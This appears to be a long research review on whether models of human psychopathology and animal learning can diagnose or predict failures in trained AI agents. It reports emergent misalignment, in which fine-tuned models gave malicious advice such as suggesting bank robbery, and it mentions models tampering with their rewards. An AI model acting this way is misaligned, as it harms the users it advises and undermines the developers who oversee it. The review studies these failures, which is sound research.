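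The paper's strongest result is that an instruction to answer normally worked less well when several symptoms were active together than when only one was, even after the researchers allowed for the overall strength of the activity. The difference grew with model size, and most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters showed the reverse. The paper argues that if the models had just been keeping their answers coherent, a single consistent symptom should have been harder to correct than a mixture. It answers the objection that the models are merely matching patterns by saying that they could do this and also run a disorder-like computation. It dismisses the persona explanation as too vague to test, but admits that its experiments don't cleanly exclude every alternative.

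Schulz and Scheuber suggest testing the persona explanation by telling a copy of the model to act the character and seeing whether it changes in the same way, or by removing the internal pattern that carries the character and seeing whether the change remains. The symptom patterns came from sentences that express each symptom, so they could easily belong to a gloomy character that the model learned from text. None of the twelve symptoms is a belief about control. The closest are low self-esteem and avoidance of risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about helplessness even if the paper's interpretation is right.

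### The audit

These weaknesses are common. Schulz and Scheuber rated all 43 studies in their audit against the three criteria. They already knew 15 of them and found most of the others by a systematic search. The ratings were as follows:

| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history caused the change | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Nothing but a shared process explains it | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
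| It fits one account and not its rivals | 0 | 8 | 35 | 0 |

One study is missing from the middle row because no alternative explanation applied to it. Most studies compared the machine with an identical copy, but usually recorded only an output, such as a questionnaire score.

No study of a model trained on text ran a test that ruled out extrapolation from that text. None measured a forecast or used a told copy. In nine studies the problem didn't arise, either because the agents had never read anything or because the researchers had altered the model's internals and given every condition the same input. In 12 of the 13 contradicted studies, a description, an instruction or a change in the input's content was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect. A gambling study has a related weakness. Chatbots set their own bets on a losing slot machine, and half of the prompts mentioned that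 the machine might have hidden patterns. The chatbots' reasoning showed the most signs of an illusion of control with those prompts.

The three studies that compared rival accounts were inconclusive for different reasons. One concerned disorganised speech in psychosis, and its results matched neither account alone. Another compared lost connections between neurons with faulty reward processing as causes of depression, but it counted symptoms afterwards instead of deriving each account's predictions in advance. The third, Schulz's own experiment with yoked language models, had no told copy. Only that experiment and a study of models that learned to tamper with their rewards produced a state in a language model purely through the consequences of its actions.

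No person checked the audit's ratings. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the 43 studies and GPT-6 Astra rated them again independently, and two language models could make the same mistakes. The models agreed on the overall class of 41 studies, but less often on the alternatives criterion, where the judgements are harder. Schulz and Scheuber also included Schulz's own preprint in the sample. They didn't rate it generously, but their standard favours studies like it, in which the state comes from rewards rather than a description.

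The criteria don't cover how large a study is or whether anyone has replicated it. Applying them strictly could also lead someone to reject a real effect, because a result that the forecasts predicted doesn't count in an account's favour even if the account is true. Schulz and Scheuber haven't measured how often that would happen, and they have tried the forecast test on only one published study.

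### Does a diagnosis have to match a human process?

Researchers have raised similar doubts about AI safety research in general. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, criticise work that uses human concepts such as deception to describe harmful behaviour in models. They argue that vague concepts, fragile datasets, weak experimental designs and too few causal interventions lead researchers to read too much into what models do. They propose levels of evidence and a checklist, because developers and regulators may rely on the results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts to teach apes language, which it says failed because researchers were biased, lacked rigour and never settled what would count as evidence. It still treats the risks from AI as serious, and calls for better experiments for that reason.

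A safety engineer could reply that if an agent stops trying after a certain kind of training, its developers need to detect and fix this whether or not it resembles human depression. Schulz and Scheuber accept this. They don't fault safety studies for not testing whether a model's process matches a human one, because those studies are meant only to establish whether the model is safe.

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) shows what such a diagnosis might look like. It lists "neuroses" of robots that navigate a grid and pairs each with a simple detector and a remedy. For example, a robot may always step to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear value. If its current square has a value of 0.1 and the lowest value among its neighbours is 0.3, it moves to that neighbour. The square it just left is now the neighbour with the lowest value, so it moves back, and it repeats this forever.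 A program can detect the loop by checking the robot's recent positions for short cycles, and a small penalty for undoing the last move breaks it, whether or not the robot is neurotic in any human sense.

Howard thinks such local remedies aren't enough, because a robot can keep taking long detours around a place where something bad once happened, even when it can see the whole map and a safe direct route. A developer would then have to change how the robot stores and uses bad experiences.

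The engineer's reply works less well for the other two criteria. An agent that gives up needs a new conversation if the cause is a discouraging transcript in its context, but more training if the cause is its weights. If it is playing a defeated character, it may need a different fix. Even developers with no interest in psychiatry could therefore choose the wrong fix if they skip the controls.

The reply also doesn't cover a developer who chooses a treatment based on a model of helplessness. For example, early experience of control should protect an agent that keeps something like a running estimate of how controllable its situations are. If the agent has only stopped exploring, a temporary bonus for trying may be enough. The developer therefore needs to know whether the agent keeps such an estimate, regardless of whether people do.

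## Can an agent's training history predict how it will generalize?

Developers would rather forecast a misgeneralization from an agent's training than diagnose it afterwards. In 2026, Brown and Young could usually predict from training which of two objects an agent would go for in a simple maze. Their model closely resembles a theory of how animals learn to expect food or shocks, and doesn't include a belief about control.

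### Two objects in a maze

Each maze was a grid of 8 by 8 squares with random walls and a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image and moved one square at a time. It got 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each move that didn't reach it. The episode ended after 200 moves if the agent hadn't reached the object.

Each of the 298 agents trained on one goal for 3 million moves, and some then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. The goals came in three colours and four shapes. In some cases, the mazes also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

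The researchers then put each agent in new mazes with two objects. They added a colour and two shapes that had never been goals, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and tested each agent in 100 mazes for each pair.

Training had never rewarded the agents for choosing consistently between objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young scored every object for each agent using the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. The chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences, which followed three patterns.

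Shape was generally more salient than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, was the least. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

Goals learned early in training also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still went for blue objects and diamonds, although it had received no reward for them during the second stage.

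When two successive goals shared a feature, agents came to value that feature more, and it kept new features from gaining value. Agents trained on another red object and then on red crosses valued red more, and crosses much less, than agents trained only on red crosses. The order of training could therefore matter a lot when goals shared a feature.

### Blocking in animals

In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found a similar effect in animals, which psychologists call blocking. An animal first learns that a tone predicts a shock. The experimenter then presents the tone and a light together, followed by the same shock. The animal learns little about the light, because the tone already predicts the shock.

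The Rescorla-Wagner model, which *How common is a common error term?* describes, explains blocking with one rule:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the association between a cue and an outcome, and ΔV is how much it changes on one trial. λ is the strongest association the outcome can support, and α and β are learning rates for the cue and the outcome. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. If the tone alone has reached λ, then λ − ΣV is zero and the light gains no strength. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains that Rescorla and Wagner changed an earlier rule that calculated the error separately for each cue. Under that rule, the light would have gained as much strength as if the tone were absent.

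The model can account for the other patterns in the mazes. A more salient cue has a larger α, so it takes a larger share of what there is to learn. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* uses this to explain overshadowing, in which a strong cue leaves little for a weak one. Only the associations of cues present on a trial change, so an old association can survive while the animal learns about something else.

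Blocking is less reliable in animals than its place in textbooks suggests. Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) reported 15 experiments that failed to reproduce it in *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect*. They accepted that the effect exists but argued that it is harder to obtain than psychologists had assumed. A rule's prominence in psychology is therefore weak evidence that it will describe a neural network, so Brown and Young had to test theirs on the agents.

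### Simulating what training does to an agent's values

A method called latent policy gradients replaces the 4.8 million weights of an agent's network with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. It then simulates how training would change these numbers.

The value of an object is

v = φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and a 0 for everything else. w is the ten hidden numbers, and S is a table of how readily the agent learns about each feature and how learning about one affects the others. In the simplest case, v is the value of the object's colour plus the value of its shape.

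If the object is alone in the maze, the model gives the agent a probability p = e^v/(1 + e^v) of reaching it. The simulated training changes w in 100 small steps to increase

J = p + τh(p), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second rewards some randomness, because real agents don't become perfect. The slope of J with respect to p is 1 − τv, so the value of the goal rises until it reaches 1/τ and then stops. If the agent has a second stage of training, the simulation continues from the numbers at the end of the first stage.

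When features don't affect one another, each feature of the goal gains value in proportion to

k(1/τ − v)

where k is how readily the agent learns about that feature. This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with 1/τ in place of λ, apart from a factor that affects only the speed of learning.

As an example, let 1/τ be 1.5 and let all values start at zero. Suppose the agent learns about crosses twice as fast as about anything else, which is roughly how crosses compared with red in the fitted model. After training on red crosses, the two features must add up to 1.5, so red is worth 0.5 and cross is worth 1. Earlier or later training changes this:

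| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the third row, a red cross is already worth 0.75 when the second stage begins, because it is red. That leaves only 0.75 to gain, and the cross shape gets two-thirds of it. The agent ends up valuing crosses half as much as it would have without the earlier training on diamonds. If this agent meets a green cross and a green diamond, and green is worth nothing to it, the model predicts that it will go to the diamond 44% of the time, the cross 35% and neither 21%, even though its most recent training was entirely on crosses.

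The rule also predicts an effect that psychologists call overexpectation. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes an experiment in which animals learned separately that each of two cues predicted a reward, then received the same reward after both cues together. Their responses to each cue weakened because the cues together had predicted more than one reward. In the maze model, an agent trained on blue crosses and then on red diamonds would value a red cross at 1.75, above the limit of 1.5. Rewarding it for reaching red crosses in a third stage should therefore slightly reduce the value it places on both red and crosses. Brown and Young didn't train any agents in three stages, so they couldn't check this.

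### How good were the predictions?

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers: 55 in S, plus τ and a starting value for w. All 298 agents share them. The researchers chose the numbers that minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predicted and actual choices, then compared the model with simpler ones. Lower is better in this table:

| Model | New training histories | Fitted on one stage, tested on two | Fitted without distractors, tested with them |
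|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Trains on all stages at once | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Features don't affect one another | 0.179 | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The last two columns are the most impressive because the model was fitted only to agents with one stage of training. It still predicted the effects of two-stage training much better than guessing or looking only at the last goal.

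When Brown and Young fitted the model to all the data, its error was 0.151. The lowest error possible for any model that adds up feature values was 0.125, which would have come from fitting each agent's feature values directly to its choices. So the model achieved about 89% of the improvement over guessing that such a model could achieve. It picked the right object in 87.7% of the clear cases, or 79.0% when the researchers left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

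The order of training matters a lot for some pairs of goals but explains surprisingly little of the overall variation. A model that ignored order did almost as well on new training histories as one that included it, though the gap was larger when the researchers moved from one-stage to two-stage training. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not capture the effects of order well.

They also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history. A bigger limitation for forecasting is that they designed the objects themselves, so they knew which features the agents might come to value. To forecast the CoinRun failure this way, a researcher would first have to think of the wall as a possible goal.

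### Training that doesn't need a forecast

The adversarial training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoids this problem, because nobody has to guess what the wrong goal might be. It relies on regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible score in a level θ:

regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V is the expected total of the intended reward, and the maximum is over all policies π′. Ordinary training maximizes the average of V over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training aims to minimize the policy's highest regret across levels.

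The paper proves that if this training gets within ε of the ideal, the policy will score within ε of the best possible in any new mix of the same levels. Because the agent can see which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible in every level and so has zero regret in all of them. A policy within ε of that ideal has a regret of at most ε in its worst level, and its regret in any mix of levels can't exceed its regret in the worst one.

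Ordinary training has no such guarantee, because it can leave an agent pursuing the stand-in if the two goals differ in too few training levels. If the agent later meets only levels where they differ, it could lose almost all the available reward, whereas with minimax regret it would lose at most ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner, so it could learn to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse used keys to open chests. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so collecting every key was worthwhile, but the test levels had ten keys and three chests.

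With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal only if about 10% of the training levels distinguished that goal from the stand-in, or about 1% in the world with the dish. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the levels distinguished the goals. The best method also edited levels to create similar ones, and the researchers supplied it with the highest achievable score for each level. It worked in all three worlds even when only one original level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

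Developers usually don't know the highest possible score, so a more realistic version used the best score the agent had achieved in that level. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. If an agent has never done well in a level, its estimated regret there is small, so the adversary is less likely to choose that level. A false belief persists in much the same way when an agent never tries.

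The theorem also covers only levels the adversary can choose, and assumes the reward is correct in all of them. When no training level distinguished the goals, the method helped only if its edits could create a level that did. So minimax regret is a good way to prevent some misgeneralization, but it doesn't predict what an already trained agent will do.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Language models can generalize much further than the maze agents. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) the finished GPT-4o model on 6,000 coding answers with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. This largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

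Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers could also cause the effect. Because a reward contains far less information than a written example, the researchers suspected that training was drawing on something already present in the model.

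To find it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They looked for features that became more active after the bad training, then tested the effects of strengthening or weakening them. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later described an "assistant persona" feature that became less active in misaligned models. Strengthening that feature brought the models' misalignment below 1%.

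Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Later training on examples of bad advice strengthens a character who gives bad advice, because that character makes the examples more likely, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. This is a little like a maze agent that trains on red diamonds and learns to pursue anything red.

The feature could also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but the usual tests detected no misalignment until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. This kind of misalignment is easy to reverse, and about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it.

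Several later studies support the idea that the characters form before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions in a model's activity that correspond to character traits form early in pretraining and still affect its behaviour after all later stages. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traced the features linked to misalignment to web pages about villains and domination. But the topic alone was not enough to cause misalignment, because fine-tuning models on those pages didn't make them misaligned, whereas fine-tuning them on model-written questions and answers with the same content did.

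*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the strongest causal evidence. Before any bad training, Nadaf recorded how a 14-billion-parameter model's activity differed when the same answer was attributed to a reckless speaker rather than a careful one. Removing this pattern of activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may simply have prevented the model from playing any bad character.

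Nadaf also used the direction of the first training step to predict how far the model's preference for misaligned answers would later move on different questions, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. Like Schulz's forecast from the weights, this one uses no theory of belief. But it mostly predicted which questions any training would easily shift, and training on the harmless version of the code shifted them too.

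### Is it a character or just similarity?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation, that fine-tuning simply switches on an evil character. Before fine-tuning a model on bad data, they measured how close its internal activity on a test question was to its activity on the training questions. The closer the two were, the more malicious the model's answers became after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and maliciousness was −0.73. Models that were only instructed to act evil showed no such consistent pattern, though one might have expected them to if the persona explanation were right.

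The format of the training data also mattered a lot. Changing only the format, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by about half on average. Removing a "misalignment direction" found in a model trained on insecure code was meant to reduce misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice, but misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%.

The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates the evidence for the theory. Li and colleagues averaged the answers to groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the network layer where it was strongest. In three of their four datasets, the questions closest to the training data were also the most open-ended, which leaves more room for a malicious answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a different method in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and could explain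 20% to 50% of the variation between individual questions from the model's activity before fine-tuning.

The two explanations may be compatible. A character learned earlier could determine what kind of behaviour spreads, while similarity to the training data determines where it appears. Other researchers favour neither explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* interprets the effect as a breakdown in the model's ability to keep characters distinct. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) considers the cause unsettled and cites evidence that measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers.

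### Would a measure of control have helped?

A measure of control could have helped little here, as with the CoinRun agent, because all 298 maze agents had control and would have received similar estimates. The closest thing to such a measure in Brown and Young's model is the starting value of w, which they fitted at −0.37. This value makes an untrained agent slightly reluctant to pursue anything, but it is the same for every agent. The model's predictions differ between agents only because training changes which features each agent values.

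A small psychological model can predict how training will generalize, at least in a maze, but the model that succeeded comes from the study of conditioning and tracks valued features. These experiments are not evidence against using models of control for agents that give up, because none of the agents went through a period without control.

In models of helplessness, the modeller has to decide which situations a learner treats as the same kind, and the results may help with this weakness. Brown and Young estimated similarity from agents' choices, and Li and colleagues measured it inside the network before training. These models could use either measure to predict where an agent will apply what it has learned about control.

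## Which experiments would test the borrowed models on trained agents?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on trained agents in which the main explanations of helplessness all predict different results. Schulz's experiment with yoked language models comes closest, but the models carried no memory into the test, and the test measured how fast they learned, not whether they kept trying. We can still use published models to work out what each explanation predicts, but none of the predictions below is a reported result.

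Schulz and Scheuber show how to derive such predictions, using compulsive behaviour as an example. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may repeat a pointless action because they have a poor grasp of what it achieves, or because a cue triggers the habit too strongly. Suppose an agent learns to respond to a cue for a reward, and the reward then becomes worthless. If the agent has a poor grasp of outcomes, it should keep responding whether its training was short or long. If habit is the cause, it should keep responding only after long training, and should stop once researchers silence the internal pathway from cue to response. Schulz and Scheuber base each prediction on the theory's published statements, because a theory read loosely enough will fit any result.

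### A hidden switch for control

It makes sense to start with a small agent that has never read any text, since it can't be imitating descriptions of helpless people. (A language model would also need a told copy.) The agent goes through a series of rooms and spends ten steps in each. On every step it either presses a button, normally at a price of 0.2, or waits for free. A hidden switch determines whether this choice affects the reward:

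| Kind of room | Chance of a reward of 1 after pressing | Chance after waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Control, pressing works | 90% | 0% |
| Control, waiting works | 0% | 90% |
| No control, rich | 90% | 90% |
| No control, barren | 0% | 0% |

The two kinds of room with control are equally common, and so are the two without. Waiting therefore leads to reward in half of the rooms whether or not the agent has control, and an agent that only waits learns nothing about the switch. This matters because a false belief about control can persist only if waiting doesn't reveal whether the agent has control. Ligneul and colleagues designed their shapes task so that control varied independently of how predictable the world was. Here control also varies independently of how much reward an agent gets by acting at random.

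Researchers would train the agent on many thousands of series of rooms. For each series, they would draw a new share of rooms in which the agent has control, anywhere from 0 to 100%, and let the agent keep its memory throughout the series. The agent would see the penalty for a press, which would vary, and on some steps the researchers would choose its action. An agent that learns to do well across these series should estimate the share roughly as the counting rule does.

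The researchers then freeze the weights and make three copies of the agent. They put two of the copies through eight rooms, making both press five times and wait five times in each room, in the same order. The copy with control gets four rooms where pressing works and four where waiting works. The yoked copy gets four rich rooms and four barren ones. Each copy receives an average of 36 rewards in 80 steps, 18 of them after a press. The yoked copy can't get its partner's rewards step by step, as yoked animals do, because the two copies take the same actions and would then have the same link between actions and rewards.

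The third copy has no exposure to the button. It waits for 80 steps with the button locked and gets about as many rewards as the others, but those rewards give it no information about control.

The control each copy actually had is worth checking. In *Causal inference and learned helplessness*, Hew and Bramley recalculated each step as if the participant had left the sliders alone. In the early rounds, 92% of interventions by people with little control made no difference to the reward, as did 72% of those by people with good control. The two groups' experiences were therefore more alike than the design suggests. With a simulated agent, researchers can measure control exactly by rerunning each step with the other action and the same random numbers.

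In the test, every copy enters one last room, where pressing works. It waits twice, gets nothing, and on the final step can press once for a stated deduction from its reward. If it estimates that a fraction p of rooms have control, the expected reward from pressing is about 0.9p before the deduction, so it should press whenever the deduction is smaller than that.

A longer test could miss the effect, because with three attempts left and a penalty of 0.2 per press, an agent that plans well should still press even if it puts its chance of control at only 10%. An easy test may miss helplessness in animals too. In *Learned helplessness in the rat*, inescapable shock impaired rats' later bar pressing when they had to press three times to escape, but not when fewer presses were enough.

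### Where the explanations disagree

Each row of the table lists one explanation's predictions for six tests. "Harm" means pressing less or learning more slowly than the copy with no exposure.

| Explanation | Yoked against unexposed, rewards matched | Many short rooms against one long one | Test room unlike the exposure | A few forced successes | Memory cleared | Unrelated supervised task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
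| Hierarchical belief | Yoked copy presses less | Many do more harm | Less harm | Restore pressing gradually | Harm disappears | Normal speed |
| Default passivity | No difference | No difference | No difference | Help both copies equally | Only the copy with control changes | Normal speed |
| Rare reward | No difference | No difference | Less harm | Restore pressing, but so do free rewards | Harm disappears | Normal speed |
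| Loss of plasticity | Yoked copy learns more slowly | Depends on how much the rooms' lessons conflict | Same harm | Little help | Harm remains | Slow |

When rewards are matched, the rare-reward explanation predicts no harm, because 45% of the yoked copy's presses were rewarded. Its other predictions apply to a further experiment in which presses are rarely rewarded. This row comes from *Learned Helplessness and Learned Prevalence*.

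A low starting belief can look like default passivity. Suppose training mostly on series with little control leaves an agent starting as if it had already met eight uncontrollable rooms. Its estimate of control is then 0.10 without exposure, 0.06 after eight more uncontrollable rooms and 0.50 after eight rooms with control. The yoked copy barely differs from the unexposed one, while the copy that had control differs greatly from both. Researchers therefore need to measure the unexposed copy's belief before they interpret the comparison.

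Forced successes can help distinguish a belief about control from discouragement over rare rewards. After eight rooms without control, an experimenter could make the copy try both actions in three rooms where pressing works. Under the counting rule, the copy's estimate of the chance that it can control a room rises from 0.10 to 0.31. Three rich rooms would give it even more rewards, but it would also get them for waiting, so its estimate should fall to 0.08. If discouragement is the problem, the rich rooms should help at least as much as the rooms where pressing works.

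In a related animal experiment, researchers "put through" some rats, forcing them to make an escape response until they learned it. These rats didn't become passive later, but their yoked partners did. This is evidence that forced success prevents helplessness, but not that it cures it.

For the comparison with unlike rooms, researchers could change the colours and layout, then replace the button with a door, and finally use a different kind of task. Hiroto and Seligman found that helplessness learned from noise could carry over to anagrams, so a belief might transfer quite far. The experimenters have to state in advance how similarly the agent represents two rooms, for instance by comparing the network's activity in them before the exposure, because otherwise they could explain any pattern of transfer afterwards.

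The last two tests are informative only if the weights can change. With frozen weights, clearing the memory always removes any effect, and the agent can't lose plasticity. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with learning on during exposure. To isolate plasticity, they could carry only the weights forward and train the copies on the right answers to a new task, as Schulz did in the second yoked experiment. That experiment had no unexposed copies, though, so it didn't show whether lack of control reduces plasticity.

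This second run also helps distinguish collapsed exploration from a belief stored in the weights. In either case, the agent should still press too little after its memory is emptied, yet learn an unrelated supervised task at normal speed. But the collapse depends on how many updates discouraged pressing, so it shouldn't matter whether those updates came from one room or eight.

### One long room or eight short ones

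The counting rule treats each room as one piece of evidence, however long the agent stays there. Its formula is (1 + c)/(2 + c + u), so eighty steps in a single uncontrollable room give an estimate of 1/(2 + 1), or one third, while eighty steps spread over eight such rooms give 1/(2 + 8), or one tenth.

| History | Estimated share of rooms with control | Highest price worth paying for one press |
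|---|---|---|
| Eight rooms with control | 9/10 | 0.81 |
| No exposure | 1/2 | 0.45 |
| One room without control, 80 steps | 1/3 | 0.30 |
| Eight rooms without control, 10 steps each | 1/10 | 0.09 |

Both copies have had 80 steps without control, but at the normal penalty of 0.2, the copy from the single room should press and the copy from the eight rooms should not.

This holds only if the agent recognises each room as uncontrollable. Five presses and five waits are plenty for that, because both actions soon earn rewards in a rich room, and ten failures in a row in a barren room would be extremely unlikely if either action worked. But if the agent chooses its own actions, it has little reason to press in a rich room, because waiting already earns rewards. It would then never learn whether its choice mattered, and its estimate would stay at one half. The agent also has to detect that it has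 entered a new room, or it will treat all eight rooms as one.

The model of Rigoli and colleagues predicts the opposite result, because specific controllability S returns to its starting value in each new context, while generalised controllability G keeps moving towards S in small steps. Suppose S starts at 1 in each room and shrinks by 10% per step, while G starts at 1 and moves 5% of the way towards S at each step. After 80 steps in one room, G is about 0.03. After ten steps in each of eight rooms, it is about 0.63.

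More harm from many rooms would support the counting rule, while more harm from one long room would support Rigoli and colleagues' model. If the number of rooms made no difference, neither model of belief would seem right with these settings.

### Estimating the belief from choices

Real agents choose somewhat randomly, so the highest price worth paying won't be a sharp limit. A simple model of the final choice is

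P(press) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(0.9pρ − price)))

β measures how consistently the agent picks the better option, and ρ is how much weight it gives the reward relative to the price. The agent presses half the time when the price equals 0.9pρ. The researchers can find this halfway price precisely by restoring the same memory thousands of times and offering a different price each time.

A low halfway price could come from a low p or a low ρ. Huys and colleagues solved a similar problem with their slot machines by adding a second task. Here a second room is enough. Once the agent has repeatedly seen pressing work in a room, p is close to 1 there, and the halfway price should be about 0.9ρ. Dividing the unfamiliar room's halfway price by the familiar room's gives an estimate of p. For example, a copy with halfway prices of 0.18 and 0.60 has an estimated p of 0.3.

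Even this doesn't prove that the agent doubts its control, because it may have learned only that pressing rarely earns a reward. Granwald and colleagues couldn't separate these two beliefs in people, but a mirror-image test could, with pressing free after two failures and a price on waiting. An agent that thinks it lacks control should be as reluctant to pay for waiting as it was to pay for pressing, but an agent that thinks only that pressing rarely earns a reward should be willing to pay. The designers would have to include prices for waiting in the original training.

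Kuo and colleagues built agents with a module that predicts the next reward from the agent's history and its chosen action. A researcher could test these agents more directly by giving the module each action and comparing its predictions, as Ligneul and colleagues did with people. Equal predictions could mean that the agent doubts its control, but in a new room they could also mean that it gives pressing and waiting each a 50% chance of being the action that works. The comparison is therefore most useful after the agent has tried one of the two actions.

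### Finding the belief in the network

Behaviour alone can't show how an agent represents control. Researchers usually look for a representation by training a probe, a simple model that predicts a quantity from the network's activity. Here they would train the probe to predict the counting rule's estimate from the agent's memory, then test it on new series of rooms.

Probes can easily look better than they are. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), which looks for hidden states in agents trained by reward, scores a probe by

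recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the commonest state. If 90% of rooms lack control, a probe that is right 95% of the time has a recovery of only 0.5. The paper also warns that an agent's own behaviour may keep it in a small set of states, and it therefore also tests the probe on random play. This is a particular risk with a helpless agent, since a probe might detect that the agent has been waiting, not that it thinks it lacks control. Making all the copies take the same actions reduces the problem.

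The researchers then have to change the supposed belief and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. They could replace the part of the yoked copy's memory that encodes control with the same part from the copy that had control. If that part holds the belief, the most reward the yoked copy will give up should rise from about 0.09 to 0.81. The amount should stay the same in a room where it has already seen pressing work. A random change of equal size should have much less effect, and *When Does Reward Teach State?* also includes this check.

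*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) shows that this can succeed in transformers that learn to predict a system of interacting agents. As the networks became better at predicting, a separate representation of each agent's beliefs appeared. The researchers inserted the belief that a different sequence would have produced, and compared the network's new predictions with those of an ideal reasoner who held that belief. They could change one agent's beliefs at a time. They also tried partial replacements, which would be useful here because replacing half of a belief about control should move the price part of the way.

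*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to find language models' beliefs about their opponents in repeated games, then shifted the models' internal activity towards a different belief. The models' strategies moved closer to those suited to the new belief in only about 70% of trials, and the paper concludes that the beliefs had a weak influence on action. A language model could similarly contain an estimate of its control that probes can read, yet make little use of it.

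Experimenters can also probe language-model agents more simply, by asking them questions. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) adds a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key is in a box, to the record of an agent's actions and compares the model's scores for the two answers. These agents' beliefs can lag behind what they have observed. The same method could be used to ask whether the choice of button affects the reward, but the answer may reflect what a person would say after such a record rather than what the agent believes.

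Schulz and Scheuber doubt that researchers can often change one quantity inside a network without changing others, because current networks tend to mix quantities together. Kuo and colleagues' design may help, because their agents' policy receives information about the past only through a small set of numbers. A belief about control would have to pass through those numbers, so researchers would have fewer places to look for it.

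### What a diagnosis has to beat

Even a real belief about control may be useless for diagnosis if simpler measurements predict the same failures. Developers already track how much reward an agent earns. They can easily calculate the entropy of its policy (how random its choices are) and can estimate its plasticity from a short training run.

A fair test would need a few hundred agents with different histories. In one set of environments, researchers would take these three measurements and estimate each agent's control prior. In another set, they would record how often each agent failed to use control that was worth using. They would then fit two forecasts of that failure rate, one using only the three measurements and one that also used the control prior, and compare them on agents and environments left out of the fitting. The control prior has diagnostic value only if including it makes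 the forecast more accurate.

This could happen with two copies that have each spent 80 steps in rich rooms without control, one in a single room and the other in eight. They have earned about the same reward. Both would wait every time if left to choose, so their entropy is zero, and their weights are identical, so their plasticity is equal. But if pressing deducts 0.2 from the reward, the counting rule predicts that only the copy from the single room will press in the test. A developer would need an estimate of the control prior to know which copy was going to fail.

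Such pairs may be rare outside an experiment designed to produce them. An agent that has lacked control has usually also earned little reward and stopped varying its actions, so the ordinary measurements would reveal the problem anyway. Ratings of perceived control likewise added nothing to Hew and Bramley's predictions of how often people acted. And if only a few agents in a thousand have the problem, most alarms will be false unless the test has an extremely low false-positive rate.

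An even simpler alternative is to put the agent in the new environment and watch what it does. This takes seconds with a small simulated agent. Estimating the control prior is useful only when a direct test would be slow or dangerous, or when developers don't know which environments to try.

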